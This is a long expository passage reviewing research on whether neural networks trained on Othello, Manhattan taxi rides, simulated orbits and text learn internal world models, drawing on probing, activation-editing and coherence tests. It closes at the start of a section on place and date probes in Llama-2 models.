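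Edits had almost no errors with either the 192 separate Othello directions or the square and state vectors that Lee and colleagues replaced them with, so successful edits can't show which description is closer to the network's own. The square vectors also revealed a pattern that the separate directions had hidden. For a typical square, about 60 percent of the most similar vectors belonged to its neighbours on the board. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself uses square and state vectors, and they had to know which structure to look for.

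An analyst can narrow the possibilities with some checks. The erasure test by Singh and colleagues rules out a second linear copy of the Othello board at the layer they tested, but it doesn't rule out that the network represents other facts that nobody has labelled. An analyst can also start from the network's behaviour, for example by grouping street intersections by the moves the network treats as legal.

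To test directly whether the labelled facts are complete, an analyst could rebuild the activations from those facts alone and let the network continue from there. With only the 243 Sudoku facts, the network should make mistakes. Suppose a cell already holds a 5 and there is no 3 in its row, column or box. Those facts would still allow a 3 in that cell, so the network must also keep track of which cells are full.

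## Did the taxi network learn the map of Manhattan?

Probing or editing a network requires access to its activations and a guess about what they represent. Researchers can also test for a world model using only the network's outputs, by checking whether they could all come from one consistent world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this for networks trained on taxi rides and concluded that they were far from having learned the street map. Two years later, other researchers looked inside one of the same networks and found an accurate map.

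Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of Manhattan taxi trips from public records and represented the city as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each ride as a line of text that gives the origin and destination, lists the turns as compass directions (such as "N NW NE E") and finishes with an end marker. The networks received no map or coordinates, so they had to learn from the rides which turns each intersection allows and where those turns lead.

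The researchers made three sets of rides and trained a separate network on each:

- **Shortest paths.** These are 2.9 million shortest routes between real pickup and drop-off points.
- **Noisy shortest paths.** These are 31 million routes that are shortest once every street has a random delay, which imitates traffic.
- **Random walks.** These are 91 million rides that take a random legal street at every intersection. The destination is simply the place where the ride ends.

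### Why the next turn is not enough

The test treats the city as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each allowed action. For a taxi ride, the state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. Othello and chess also fit the definition.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that if such a machine has no redundant states, then for any two of its states, some sequence of actions is legal from one and illegal from the other. But that sequence may be long, and the two states may be indistinguishable until its last action.

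Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Any column with space left is a legal move, so the state is just the number of discs in each column. Suppose the board has 1,000 rows and a program picks columns at random without keeping a record of the game. On more than 99 percent of possible boards no column is full, so any move the program picks is legal, and it would score almost perfectly on a test of single moves. To expose it, a tester has to check sequences of moves. For example, if a column has three free places on one board and five on another, four more discs in that column are legal only on the second.

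### Compression and distinction

The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. Let s be a ride so far and q(s) the state it leads to. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every step of it a probability above 1 percent. They then check two things, which together make up coherence:

- **Compression.** If q(s₁) = q(s₂), the network should accept the same continuations after s₁ as after s₂. The researchers sample 30 continuations after one ride and check whether the network also accepts them after the other. One disagreement is enough for the pair to fail.
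- **Distinction.** If q(s₁) ≠ q(s₂), some continuations are legal only after s₁. Distinction recall takes the shortest of these and measures what share the network also accepts only after s₁. Distinction precision starts from the network's side: of the shortest continuations that it accepts only after s₁, it measures what share really are legal only after s₁.

The random Connect-4 program shows why both are necessary. It treats all boards alike, so it passes every compression test but has a distinction recall of zero.

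| Training rides | Legal next turn | Intersection read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and no network was perfect. The three networks look about equally good on the two older measures, but the shortest-path networks do badly on all the newer ones. The random-walk network distinguishes different states almost perfectly but fails to treat equal states alike in half of the cases. That failure did not show up when Vafa and colleagues limited the continuations to a single turn; the network's compression score was then 100 percent.

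Compression is a strict measure. If the 30 continuations were independent, a network that agreed on 97.7 percent of them would still fail half the pairs. The score also depends on the cut-off. When the researchers lowered it from 1 percent to one in a million, the random-walk network's compression rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11 because almost any continuation counted as accepted. None of the cut-offs they tried gave good scores on every measure.

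The shortest-path networks' training partly explains their low recall. They learned to predict efficient routes, so they should give a low probability to legal turns away from the destination. Even a perfect predictor of shortest paths would therefore reject many legal continuations. Training explains their compression results less well, since the best route from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

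### A map drawn from the rides

To show what the scores mean, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that each network's rides imply. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and follows 6,400 generated rides one at a time. As long as a ride is legal, the algorithm adds the real streets. When a ride makes an illegal turn, the algorithm invents the street that lets the ride continue longest. Invented streets can't be longer than half a mile (a mile in some versions), and only a limited number of streets can leave each intersection.

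Even with this generous procedure, the random-walk network's map contained many impossible streets. Some were labelled "north-west" but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. With the tightest limits, the algorithm couldn't fit 1,987 of the 6,400 rides. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa describes getting one map of Manhattan after a right turn and a completely different one after a left turn.

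A network with a perfect map might still make an occasional mistake when writing out a route. As a control, the researchers took correct rides and changed a random direction in 20 percent of them, to match the share of the network's rides that were invalid. The map drawn from these altered rides was much closer to the real one than the network's map was, so isolated random errors can't explain the network's map.

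But the control doesn't rule out that the network learned the map correctly and loses track of the taxi's position. After one wrong label in the control, the rest of the ride still fits the real streets, so the algorithm usually needs to invent only one street. A network with the wrong position would make turn after turn that is legal somewhere else, and each could require another invented street.

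The researchers also tested the networks on detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination. The table shows the share of rides that remained valid.

| Training rides | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
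| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Detours caused the shortest-path networks to fail, but the random-walk network performed well until the researchers overrode most of its turns. When they replaced turns with the legal turn the network rated least likely, somewhat like Balogh and Jelasity's attacks on chess networks, 93 percent of its rides stayed valid with half of the turns replaced and 51 percent with three quarters replaced. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* therefore overstates the result when it reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail.

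### The same measures on Othello

Vafa and colleagues then tested the two original Othello networks. The network trained on random games had a compression score of 0.98, a distinction precision of 0.99 and a recall of 1.00. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When they replaced 10 percent of the moves with random legal ones, the random-game network completed 97 percent of its games legally and the championship network completed 5 percent.

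This fits the taxi results, where the networks trained on random rides scored best. In the MIT article, Vafa suggests that random players show a network the full range of moves, including bad ones that champions would never make. A network trained only on good moves has little chance to learn what happens after bad ones.

The paper also includes eight language models that have long been superseded, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The task was to work out how three people are seated from a list of statements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a unique answer, but its compression score was only 0.21: after two lists that left the same arrangements open, it usually disagreed with itself about some further statement. The best score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5. (The paper's text says that no model exceeded 40 percent, which its own table contradicts.)

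### Inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the 48-layer network trained on random walks. For each intersection v, they averaged the activations over many visits, and then subtracted the average over all intersections:

u_v = c_v − c̄

The result, u_v, is that intersection's direction. To find where the network placed the taxi, they looked for the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. They tested this on rides they had not used to compute the averages. At layer 18, it identified the correct intersection at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of the intersections.

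They tested whether the network uses these directions with an edit they call teleportation:

1. Choose a destination D and two intersections, X and T, that are both one move away from it but in different directions.
2. Give the network a ride whose first move takes the taxi to X.
3. At layer 11, subtract the direction for X and add the one for T: x′ = x + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X.
4. Check whether the network's top prediction is now the move that leads from T to D.

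The edit worked in at least one case for 99.3 percent of the 4,202 testable intersections, a lenient criterion because there were about six cases per intersection. It worked in more than half of the cases for 94.0 percent of intersections, and in every case for 65.8 percent. On a sample of 200 cases, the success rate was 93 percent with the edit, zero without it and 8 percent with the directions of random intersections.

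A linear probe read the taxi's position almost as well as the averages did, with a best accuracy of 98.1 percent against 99.7. But edits along the probe's directions succeeded at most 59 percent of the time, so directions that work for reading a fact don't always work for changing it.

### Where the streets lead

A map needs a transition rule as well as a list of intersections. The rule gives the next intersection for each current intersection and turn, and a simulator needs it to move a taxi through the city. Beckmann and colleagues looked for this rule in two ways.

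In the steering test, the researchers replaced most of a short ride's activations with averages, so that they carried no information about a particular route. They then added the activation direction for one intersection, gave the network a legal move and recorded which intersection's signal grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 percent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent. This is much closer to a direct test of a transition rule than the Othello edits were, because the network receives an edited state and an action, and the next state is read out.

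In the second test, they trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, to predict the next intersection from the activations during ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2 percent of the time at intersections left out of their training, including for turns the taxi did not take. So the activations contain the information needed to find the next intersection, but the network may not compute that intersection for every possible turn.

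The two tests can give different results. In two smaller networks trained on random walks, which navigate better than the large one, the probes were right 81.9 and 94.8 percent of the time. But in the steering test, the correct intersection was among the top five for only 39.7 and 17.5 percent of streets. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that these networks rely more on earlier positions, which the artificial ride in the steering test doesn't provide.

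### A compass and a dial

Legal turns alone won't get a taxi to its destination. The network also represents the direction of the destination, in what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They sorted positions into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination, θ_b, and computed each group's average activations, μ_b, after removing the effect of the particular intersection. Two sums over the groups then give the axes of a plane:

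v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b

v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

The activations mark a point on this plane, and the angle of that point gives the bearing, with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When the researchers set the angle, the taxi followed the chosen direction over the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they removed the plane, more than 99 percent of moves were still legal, but on trips of 18 to 32 moves, the taxi reached its destination 23 percent of the time, down from 94 percent.

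Another direction in the network's activations controls how much the taxi wanders. Because the network learned from random walks, its routes were on average 3.7 times as long as necessary. Pushing the activations along this direction cut that to 1.3 times, while the share of rides that ended at the destination fell from 94.7 to 88.6 percent. An analyst can therefore change the taxi's position, heading and tendency to wander separately, at least to a useful approximation.

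### How the network loses its place

If the map is this good, something else must explain the impossible streets. Beckmann and colleagues trace them to localisation, the way the network keeps track of where the taxi is.

The network reads its own earlier estimates of the position from the activations of recent tokens and updates them, rather than working out the position from the full list of turns each time. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing those earlier estimates cut the accuracy of the current position from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Keeping only the last six gave an accuracy of 91.7 percent.

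The estimates are vulnerable to error because the directions for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages only 48 degrees, so a signal of strength 1 for one intersection registers as about 0.67 on its closest neighbour, compared with 0.31 in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues' toy network. With superposition this strong, a little noise or a weak signal for the true intersection can make a wrong one the most active.

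Many of these errors are harmless because the network groups intersections by their legal moves. The city's intersections have 104 sets of legal moves. For 91 percent of intersections, the intersection's direction is closer to the average for its own set than to the average for any other. When the network confuses two intersections from the same group, the next turn is still legal, and the earlier position estimates can correct the error before it matters.

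This grouping appears early in training. In a smaller network that Beckmann and colleagues followed from the start, the directions gave the right set of legal moves for 98 percent of intersections after 3,000 training steps, but only 22 percent passed the 90 percent test for reading the position. This confirms the main point of the Connect-4 example, since a network can get nearly every next turn right well before it can tell the intersections apart.

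The harmful slips occur mostly on rides unlike those in training. The origins and destinations that Vafa and colleagues used for their reconstructed map are typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training rides. In ordinary rides, the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination in only 0.1 percent of positions. On the long test rides, this is true of 5.4 percent of positions, and 57 percent of the illegal moves occur there.

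In that situation, the signal for the true intersection becomes much weaker, partly because it depends on the destination. When the researchers kept the route the same but replaced a nearby destination with a distant one, the signal weakened in 87 percent of cases. In a designed simulator, the taxi's position would not depend on where it was going.

Overall, 8.5 percent of the long rides contained an illegal move, and 81 percent reached the destination. About a tenth of the rides therefore stayed on real streets but failed to arrive, which says little about the map. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by what had gone wrong at layer 18:

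| Failure | Share of illegal moves | What happens | Illegal-move probability removed by clearing the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection with a similar direction is most active | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection is most active, but others add illegal moves | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | A wrong intersection with an unrelated direction is most active | 63% |
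| Give-up slip | 16% | A signal to stop the ride is active and the noise is high | 74% |

In nearly all the remaining cases, the network gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.1 percent, but the sampling picked one anyway. "Clearing the noise" means removing everything from the 244 position dimensions except the signal for the true intersection. Strengthening that signal also helped, and in cases of full corruption it helped more, removing 75 percent of the illegal-move probability. When the researchers weakened the signal and added noise on rides where the network had the right position, it began to choose illegal moves.

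### A second look at the compression score

A network can treat two rides to the same intersection differently even when it places the taxi correctly on both. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of rides that met at a shared intersection. The network failed the compression test on 94 pairs, but in all 146 it placed the taxi at the correct intersection on both rides at the point where they met.

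The disagreement arises later, during the continuations. In another test, the researchers took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and varied only the destination. When the destination was one to four moves away, the compression score was 0.98. It fell to 0.70 at 31 to 45 moves and 0.17 at 61 or more, although the network still had the right position at the meeting point in 99.8 percent of cases. More distant destinations require longer continuations, during which the network eventually loses track of its position and makes illegal moves. A compression score of 0.5 for this network therefore mainly measures how often it makes errors on long rides.

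A high score can also be misleading. Very early in training, the smaller network scored 0.40 even though it kept to real streets on only 1.8 percent of rides. Like the random Connect-4 program, it was consistent because it made the same mistakes after both rides.

### What the reply establishes

For the random-walk network, Beckmann and colleagues make a strong case that the spaghetti-like map comes largely from how the algorithm interprets a lost taxi, rather than from a false map inside the network. The control with random errors had left this possibility open. They can read the taxi's position from the network, change it with the expected effect on the next move, and both cause and reduce the errors.

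The repair is only partial. Adding the correct intersection's direction after every move raised the share of long rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, success with detours from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. If a weak position signal were the whole problem and this edit fixed it completely, the scores should have come closer to perfect.

The repair also depends on knowing where the taxi really is. The researchers tracked its location by following the moves on the true street map, so they needed a designed simulator to correct the learned one. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, but if no such map exists and someone wants to use the network for that reason, they can't make the repair this way.

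The worst scores in the original study came from the two shortest-path networks, and for these the reply gives a different answer. Later in their paper, Beckmann and colleagues apply the same measurements to all three:

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most cases | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
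| Next intersection found by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose direction gives the right set of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The shortest-path networks have a usable compass but nothing like a complete map, so the verdict of Vafa and colleagues holds for them even when we examine their internal representations. Too little training or too small a network is probably not the main reason, because the noisy shortest-path network has the same architecture as the random-walk network and processed more text in training, about 8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion.

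Vafa and colleagues could read the current intersection from the shortest-path network 91 percent of the time, so the network must have some information about the taxi's position, despite the 12.7 percent figure. That figure counts only intersections that pass a 90 percent threshold, and it uses average directions. In a direct comparison on this network, a trained probe read the position correctly 92.3 percent of the time and the averages 53.9 percent. But teleportation along the probe's directions worked in only 20.5 percent of cases. A probe can read the position on familiar routes, but the network doesn't appear to keep it in a form that supports the other uses of a map.

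Even the random-walk network is not good enough to replace a designed simulator. A routing program never loses track of the current intersection, however long the ride, but this network does, in ways that depend on the length of the route and the destination. Examining the network's internal signals partly shows when to distrust it. An analyst can check for a weak position signal, high noise or a long ride far from its goal, which gives more warning than the network's confident predictions of the next turn.

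### Training for coherence

Several researchers have tried to make networks more coherent by changing what they learn to predict. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small second network during training. It takes the transformer's final activations at one step, h_t, and the next token, x_{t+1}, and predicts the transformer's activations at the following step:

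ĥ_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})

Training reduces the gap between this prediction and the real h_{t+1}. The second network is in effect a learned transition rule, and training with it pushes the transformer to produce activations that such a rule can predict. After training, the transformer works without the second network.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both networks predict perfectly, h_t contains everything in the history that matters for the future. This is because h_t gives the probabilities of the next token, each possible token combined with h_t gives the next activations, and the same steps repeat to the end of the sequence. The theorem doesn't guarantee compact activations, since a vector that stored the entire ride would also satisfy it, so experiments are needed to show whether the method improves compression.

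On the random-walk rides, this training method raised the compression score to 0.71, compared with 0.65 for ordinary training. With random detours on 75 percent of turns, it raised the share of valid rides from 85 to 95 percent. Training a network to predict several tokens ahead also produced 95 percent valid rides with detours, but its compression score was only 0.64.

These scores aren't comparable with the original study's 0.50 because Teoh and colleagues trained a narrower network for six passes through the data instead of one and tested only trips of up to 50 moves. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test on the same networks, next-latent prediction scored 0.56 and ordinary training 0.52. The benefit is clearer inside the network. Probes found the next intersection 94.8 percent of the time with next-latent prediction, compared with 81.9 percent with ordinary training. On long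 rides, the network had the wrong position at 0.24 percent of steps, compared with 0.56 percent with ordinary training.

Training a model to predict several tokens ahead can also teach it shortcuts that don't exist. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. A small model trained to predict two steps ahead learns that both C and D lead to E. Training it to reach E from A then strengthens the step from A to D as well as the step from A to C, although no street connects A and D. In larger experiments on artificial street networks, the probability of such shortcuts remained tiny, but it rose about sixfold when the model predicted four tokens instead of one. Zhong and colleagues reduce the effect by also training the look-ahead predictions to match the activations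 that the model later computes on the real route.

They tested their method on the shortest-path taxi rides, where there was most room for improvement, but compression rose only from 0.108 to 0.143. Ordinary training on random walks reached 0.50 in the original study, so the choice of rides seems to matter far more than the training objective. Beckmann and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their comparison and suggest adding rides in which the taxi is still far from its destination after many moves.

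## Does predicting motion well mean having learned the laws of motion?

A gravitational simulator can solve problems that its builders never considered, because it applies the same few rules to all of them. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Isaac Newton's laws also covered new problems, such as the path of a cannonball. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts motion well has learned general laws like Newton's.

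The taxi study tested networks on the task they were trained for. The new test looks at how a network takes up other tasks.

### The inductive bias test

When a few examples don't settle what a rule is, a learner has to fall back on its own preferences, which researchers call its inductive bias. If a network has learned that its world consists of certain states, the new rules it picks up should depend on those states. The test checks this in four steps:

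1. Choose the world model to test for, written as a function φ that gives the true state φ(x) after each history x.
2. Toss a coin for every state to label it 0 or 1. Collect 100 histories, each with the label of the state it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means continuing its training on them. Record its answers for new histories.
4. Repeat with fresh coin tosses until there are 100 such datasets.

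Vafa and colleagues compare the answers for pairs of histories, x and x′:

respect for state = P(same answer | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinction between states = 1 − P(same answer | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

They then rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative network would get.

Their simplest world is a row of positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares it to a row of lily pads on which a frog calls out each move it makes (right, left or stay). The network receives only the calls. Suppose there are five pads and the frog starts on the first. "Right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end on pad 2, while "right, right" ends on pad 3. The table shows how two imaginary networks would answer over many rounds of coin tosses.

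| Pair of histories | Pads | Network that goes by the pad | Network that goes by the legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, stay" and "right, right, left" | 2 and 2 | Same answer every time | Same answer every time |
| "Right, stay" and "right, right" | 2 and 3 | Same answer about half the time | Same answer every time |

The second network respects states perfectly, but it can't distinguish pads 2, 3 and 4, because the frog can move either way from each of them.

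With five pads, a real transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but it scored 0.483 for respect and 0.677 for distinction. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.782 and 0.921. Scores were higher with fewer pads.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network received the positions of the star and its planets at regular intervals, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. Its predictions were very accurate, with a squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position. The error was still about 1,000 times smaller than the baseline's 100 steps ahead.

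In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on small datasets whose labels were simple functions of this state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them. When given the true force at 1 percent of the points on our solar system's orbits, the network predicted the force vectors at the remaining points poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on thousands of other solar systems, then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions of the force's strength for each of five samples of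 solar systems.

| Sample | Formula that best fits the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't even contain the distance. The search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple program that looked up the most similar known states, so the search method doesn't explain these errors. All five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, so they are probably poor summaries of predictions that follow no simple law, rather than five laws that the network computes.

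The test also depends on the planet's mass, which its orbit barely reveals because that mass cancels out of its acceleration, F/m₁ = Gm₂/r². Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses, but the formula for that network, m₁/e^r, was still wrong.

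### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues tested five types of network on Othello, and all five predicted legal moves more than 99 percent of the time. They sorted pairs of different boards by whether both boards allow the same next moves.

| Network | Respect for state | Distinction, all pairs | Distinction, same legal moves | Distinction, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
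| RNN | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network was worse at telling apart boards with the same legal moves than boards with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board, the boards they wrote often had some squares wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. The researchers conclude that the networks tend to recover only enough of the board to work out the next move.

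The table supports this tendency but also limits how much it can explain. For the transformer, the score for all pairs (0.624) is almost the same as the score for pairs with different legal moves (0.625), so pairs with the same legal moves must make up only about 1 percent of the total. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from boards that the network should have separated just to predict legal next moves.

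The coin tosses may be part of the reason, because they give unrelated labels to boards that differ by one disc. Even a network with a perfect record of every square would tend to treat such similar boards alike. The inputs were also narrow, consisting of 210 openings that play the same ten moves in different orders.

Training on Othello moves helped much more when the new task depended on the board in a natural way. The trained transformer predicted which colour had more discs with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for a copy that started from random weights. When the task was to predict which half of the board held more black discs, the figures were 96.5 and 85.5 percent. The network's representation of the board is therefore useful for some new tasks, as the successful edits to Othello-GPT would suggest.

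### Three missing preferences

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to three preferences missing from the original set-up, and added all three.

**Nearby positions should have similar representations.** Each of the 7,000 coordinate bins started as a random vector, so the network had to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the trained network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors explained only 86 percent of the variation. Using fewer bins helps. In small experiments on sine waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map of the coordinate. Liu and colleagues also removed the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

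**Small errors should not grow.** A network that generates an orbit uses its own predictions as inputs, so its mistakes can build up. When positions were represented as ordinary numbers instead of bins, small mistakes grew until the planet fell into the star or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such mistakes. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best version with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

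**The recent past should be enough.** Newton's law links three successive positions. For a short time step Δt,

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity, which depends on r_now. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, but a transformer normally has access to the whole history. Liu and colleagues imposed this preference by limiting the network's context, the number of past positions it receives.

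The context length changed what linear probes could read from the network. With two positions as context, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect), but the parameters of the orbit's ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, they recovered the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The long-context network seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve. It also predicted more accurately, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone therefore doesn't favor calculating motion from forces when the context is long.

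Two features of the experiment make the force easier to find. Every planet orbits a star of the same mass, so the force depends only on position. If the stars had different masses, as in the original experiment, two positions would not be enough to determine the strength of the pull. The acceleration is also roughly a weighted sum of three positions, by the formula above, so a linear probe could find it in any activations that hold all three. Liu and colleagues rely on such probes, which don't show that the network uses the force to compute its predictions.

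### Transformers or their training?

The reply shows that the failure isn't inherent to transformers, since the same kind of network gave very different results with other inputs and a shorter memory. The ICML conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton* attributes the change to a few simple assumptions, not to more data or larger models. This is compatible with the original study, because Vafa told MIT that his team was asking whether such models had learned the underlying laws so far, not whether they could.

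Fine-tuning may also have caused some of the failure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the network without changing its weights. On 50 out-of-distribution test sets, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. The correlation was 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning made speed and distance, but not mass, harder to read from the network's neurons. All the stars in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so the narrow data may have caused part of the damage.

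The network therefore contained information about the force before fine-tuning, but did not use it when learning the new task. The presence of that information matters more to an analyst with a good probe, while the failure to use it matters more to someone who hopes to adapt the network to new questions with a few examples.

Later work suggests that better training helps only up to a point. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the original prediction task but also trained the network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over 128 generated steps, the average squared error in position fell from 1.08 to 0.14 (in squared Earth–Sun distances), though results varied widely between training runs. They also fine-tuned several versions on 25 force labels per orbit. The cosine between the predicted and true force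 directions, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.337 for the plain network and 0.544 for the best version. That version used positions relative to the star and an extra training target for how the activations change over time.

### What an edit can act on

These results suggest that a network may keep only the distinctions that help it perform its task. An analyst who tries to read or edit any other distinction may find that the network doesn't represent it.

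In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) examined the internal representations of a network that predicts Othello moves. They called a disc useful if flipping it would change which next moves are legal. In every layer, linear probes read useful discs more accurately than the others, and the gap grew in deeper layers, but the probes still read the other discs better than chance.

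Rofin and colleagues explain this by separating the sources of the training signal. The signal from the next move helped the network represent useful discs but had no clear effect on the rest. The other discs benefited from two indirect signals. A disc that doesn't matter now may matter for a later move, and the tokens for later moves can attend back to this one. The network also uses the same weights at every turn, so a circuit it learns for positions where a disc matters also runs where it doesn't. The evidence comes from one training run and 16 central squares.

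Training therefore also rewards distinctions that matter only for later predictions. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* gives another example, from a process in which different states can have the same probabilities for the next symbol. The activations of several layers together closely matched the full beliefs about the state (R² = 0.95) but matched the next-symbol probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31).

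In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained the DreamerV3 world model on videos of a pendulum swinging without friction. Without physical labels, Bao searched the model's internal state for a quantity that stays constant during each swing, and found one that closely tracks the pendulum's energy. When the model predicted 50 frames by itself, this quantity drifted. Pushing it back towards its starting value lowered the error in the predicted images by 2.9 to 3.5 percent in all three models tested. Random corrections of similar size usually made the predictions worse, although in one model 3 of 20 worked better than the energy correction.

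The same search found no comparable constant in models trained on a pendulum that gradually loses energy, and the same kind of edit did not help. A readable quantity alone would have been weak evidence, because even untrained networks yielded quantities that correlated with energy as highly as 0.908.

Every disc in Othello may affect some later move, but a planet's own mass hardly affected anything in the original orbit data, because the simulation left out the pull between planets. The network could therefore predict every position without representing that mass. An analyst who wanted to make one planet ten times heavier and see how its neighbours' orbits changed might find no direction in the activations to edit, and the network would have learned no rule for the effect.

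## Can places and dates inside language models be read and changed?

Board games, taxi rides and orbits are small worlds with known rules, so researchers could check a network's internal state against the right answer. Language models learn from text about nearly everything, and nobody has a simulator to check most of it against. Places and dates are a partial exception because atlases and catalogues list them. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used such lists in the first large search for a map and a timeline inside a language model.

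### A map made from names

They studied Meta's Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their six lists held about 40,000 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City; 38,000 historical figures with their years of death; 31,000 songs, films and books with release dates; and 28,000 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each name or headline through the model and saved the activations of its last token in every layer.

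Let A be the table of these activations, with one row per name, and let Y hold the true coordinates or years. The probe is the set of weights W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, so that the probe is less likely to fit accidents in the data, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The method, ridge regression, has an exact solution, in which I is the identity matrix:

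W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true values that the linear probes explained for names outside their training data.

| Model | World | United States | New York City | Historical figures | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
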